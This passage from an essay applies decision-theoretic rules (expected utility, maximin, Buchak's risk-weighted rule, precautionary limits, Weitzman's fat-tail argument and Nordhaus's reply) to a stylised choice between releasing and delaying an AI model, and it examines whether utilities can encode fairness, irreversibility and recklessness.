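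A fixed limit also ignores the size of the benefits. If a successful release were worth +10,000 instead of +100, the expected utility of release would be +9,850, and the limit would still bar it. This is hard to defend as a general account of right and wrong, but a fixed limit may be a better working rule than calculating expected utility each time, because it gives a company's own analysts no reason to exaggerate the benefits. They would still have a reason to underestimate the risk.

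### When delay is dangerous too

Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids both action and inaction, because both usually carry some risk of serious harm. This problem didn't appear in the release decision because delay had a certain payoff of +30. Suppose now that delay also has a 0.5% chance of causing the same catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful competitor takes the lead. For the rule about estimates, suppose the risk of release is still between 0.1% and 3% and the risk of delay is always half as large.

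| Rule | Release | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +49 | +5 | Release |
| Maximin | −5,000 | −5,000 | Tie |
| Risk-weighted, with probabilities squared | −1.5 | −20 | Release |
| Limit of 0.1% | 1% risk | 0.5% risk | Neither allowed |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits | 1% | 0.5% | Delay |
| Worst estimate | −53 | −45 | Delay |

The strict rules work poorly here. Maximin can't choose between the options. The fixed limit forbids both, although the developer has to choose one. Minimizing the chance of catastrophe does favor one option, but it would favor the same one even if release cured every known disease. Buchak's rule now favors release instead of delay. It doubles the weight of the catastrophe under both options, and the smaller difference in risk that remains no longer outweighs the benefits of release.

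Delay can still be the safer option. Companies have an interest in saying that a rival will cause a disaster if they wait, so the 0.5% deserves as much scrutiny as the 1%. If the true figure is 0.1% rather than 0.5%, delay is worth about +25 in expectation, and Buchak's rule favors delay again.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein that we should use only a version of the precautionary principle that does not also condemn the precaution it recommends. If a 0.1% limit rules out both release and delay, we can try a less strict one. A limit of 0.75% would settle the decision by forbidding release and permitting delay. But the developer could equally well choose 2%, which would permit both. Unless Steel's version also includes a reason for choosing 0.75%, the decision depends on a number picked to avoid a deadlock.

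Sunstein also suspects that the principle appeals to people because they neglect probabilities and focus on how bad a harm would be. He points out that people's reactions to a danger are not proportional to its likelihood. Buchak agrees, but says this isn't necessarily a mistake. Under her rule, a cautious person gives more than proportional weight to a small chance of disaster but still cares whether the chance is 1% or 0.5%. Maximin ignores that difference, so Sunstein's charge of neglecting probability is fair against it.

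### Weitzman's extreme tails

Expected utility has so far been the permissive rule, but it can become the most cautious one if an analyst includes more extreme outcomes. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely catastrophes could dominate the cost-benefit analysis of climate change.

Suppose release also carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster worth −50,000, which is ten times as bad as the first and a tenth as likely. This takes another 50 off the value of release, which falls from +49 to about −1, so the developer should delay. Each further disaster that is ten times worse and a tenth as likely would take off another 50, without limit. The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme outcomes, and this tail is "fat" because the probabilities fall no faster than the harms grow. If each disaster were still ten times worse than the one before but 100 times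 less likely, the tail would be much thinner. All the extra disasters together would take off less than 6, and release would still be worth about +43.

Weitzman thought that climate change had a fat tail because scientists have limited data on how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases. When people infer a distribution from few observations, they cannot confidently rule out extreme values. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that the loss of utility grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero. The expected loss is then infinite, a result he called a "dismal theorem". It implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer.

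Weitzman concluded instead that analysts have to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, and that the results may depend heavily on this limit, which nobody knows how to set. In the fat-tailed example, a limit of −5,000 favors release, while a limit of −50,000 favors delay.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail of the probability distribution has to be fat enough, and the loss of utility has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition led to absurd results, such as requiring society to spend almost all its wealth to avoid a tiny chance of a killer asteroid strike. He added that a climate catastrophe would require governments to do nothing as the evidence accumulated. If people can learn that the danger is worse than expected and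 change course in time, much of the tail disappears.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite result should not be taken literally, but Weitzman's warning about the choice of a limit still holds because a finite loss can also dominate the calculation. Weitzman also answered the argument about changing course by noting that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. For AI, that argument is weakest when a developer can't take its decision back, such as when it publishes a model's weights.

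Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes override a sure benefit. Bounding utility prevents it, but this has odd consequences when the utilities represent lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the value of saving lives has an upper bound, there is some number of lives so large that saving them with probability *p* is better than saving any larger number with probability 0.99*p*. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold also prevents fanaticism, but it brings back the problem of the poisoned pills.

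On both Weitzman's and Nordhaus's views, a developer has to account for the tail. Putting the chance of catastrophe at 1% and scoring every catastrophe at −5,000 sets a bound on how much the tail can count, even if nobody discussed that bound.

### Can utilities encode everything?

Defenders of expected utility theory can answer complaints that it omits something by putting the missing consideration into the utilities. They can do this for many considerations, because any choices that satisfy the theory's axioms maximize the expected value of some set of utilities.

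This works well for irreversibility, because how long a loss lasts and which choices it closes off are features of the outcome. If the developer thinks that −5,000 covers only the immediate deaths in a catastrophe, and that losing the future is twice as bad as those deaths, it can add the two losses and change the number to −15,000, which makes release worth −51. This change is reasonable as long as the developer can explain it.

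Expected utility can approximate even absolute prohibitions. The encyclopedia gives an example in which the utility of saving lives can never exceed 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing, but saving enough people could justify up to about a 10% risk of one. This utility function also implies that after saving many lives, saving another counts for almost nothing, which most people who oppose killing do not believe.

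Fairness is harder to quantify. Suppose the developer thinks it is wrong to expose people to a catastrophic risk without their consent, and so subtracts 20 from both outcomes of release. The expected value of release falls from +49 to +29, below that of delay. If the developer subtracts 18 instead, release still has the higher expected value. Nobody can observe whether the right figure is 18 or 20, so a developer that wants a particular answer can choose a penalty that produces it.

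In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome suggested that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. A death that follows a fair lottery can then count as different from one that follows favoritism, but an analyst can't invent a distinction just to get the desired result. This restriction blocks the worst abuses, although people will disagree about which preferences are rational.

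The penalties should also be consistent. If a developer assigns a penalty of 20 to imposing a catastrophic risk in this decision, it should assign the same penalty when it has a more profitable model ready, and when a competitor imposes a similar risk. Publishing the penalties in advance would constrain the developer's later decisions. Expected utility theory can be used to justify any decision only if the developer can adjust the penalties after seeing each result.

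Some attitudes to risk cannot be captured by utilities unless the utilities depend on the probabilities. Suppose one safety measure cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to zero and another cuts it from 51% to 50%. With the original utilities, each measure raises the expected utility of release by 51. But someone who uses Buchak's rule with squared probabilities values the first at about 101 and the second at about 50, because squaring makes an extra percentage point of safety count for more when success is already likely. No fixed utilities for the two outcomes can reproduce that difference in an expected-utility calculation, because making the catastrophe worse raises the value of both measures equally.

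A defender could reply that a catastrophe after a 1% risk and a catastrophe after a 51% risk are different outcomes, and assign them different utilities. Buchak rejects this kind of redescription and changes the decision rule instead, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*. Her approach is clearer because it separates what people think of an outcome from what they think of taking a chance on it.

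The same difficulty arises with recklessness. If Hansson is right that dropping a brick from a building without looking is wrong even when it hits nobody, then the wrongness depends on what might have happened as well as what did. Expected utility theory can represent this if the description of the harmless outcome includes the risk that came before it. But once a description can include anything about the decision, including whether it was too risky, the developer has to decide whether the release is acceptable before assigning utilities.
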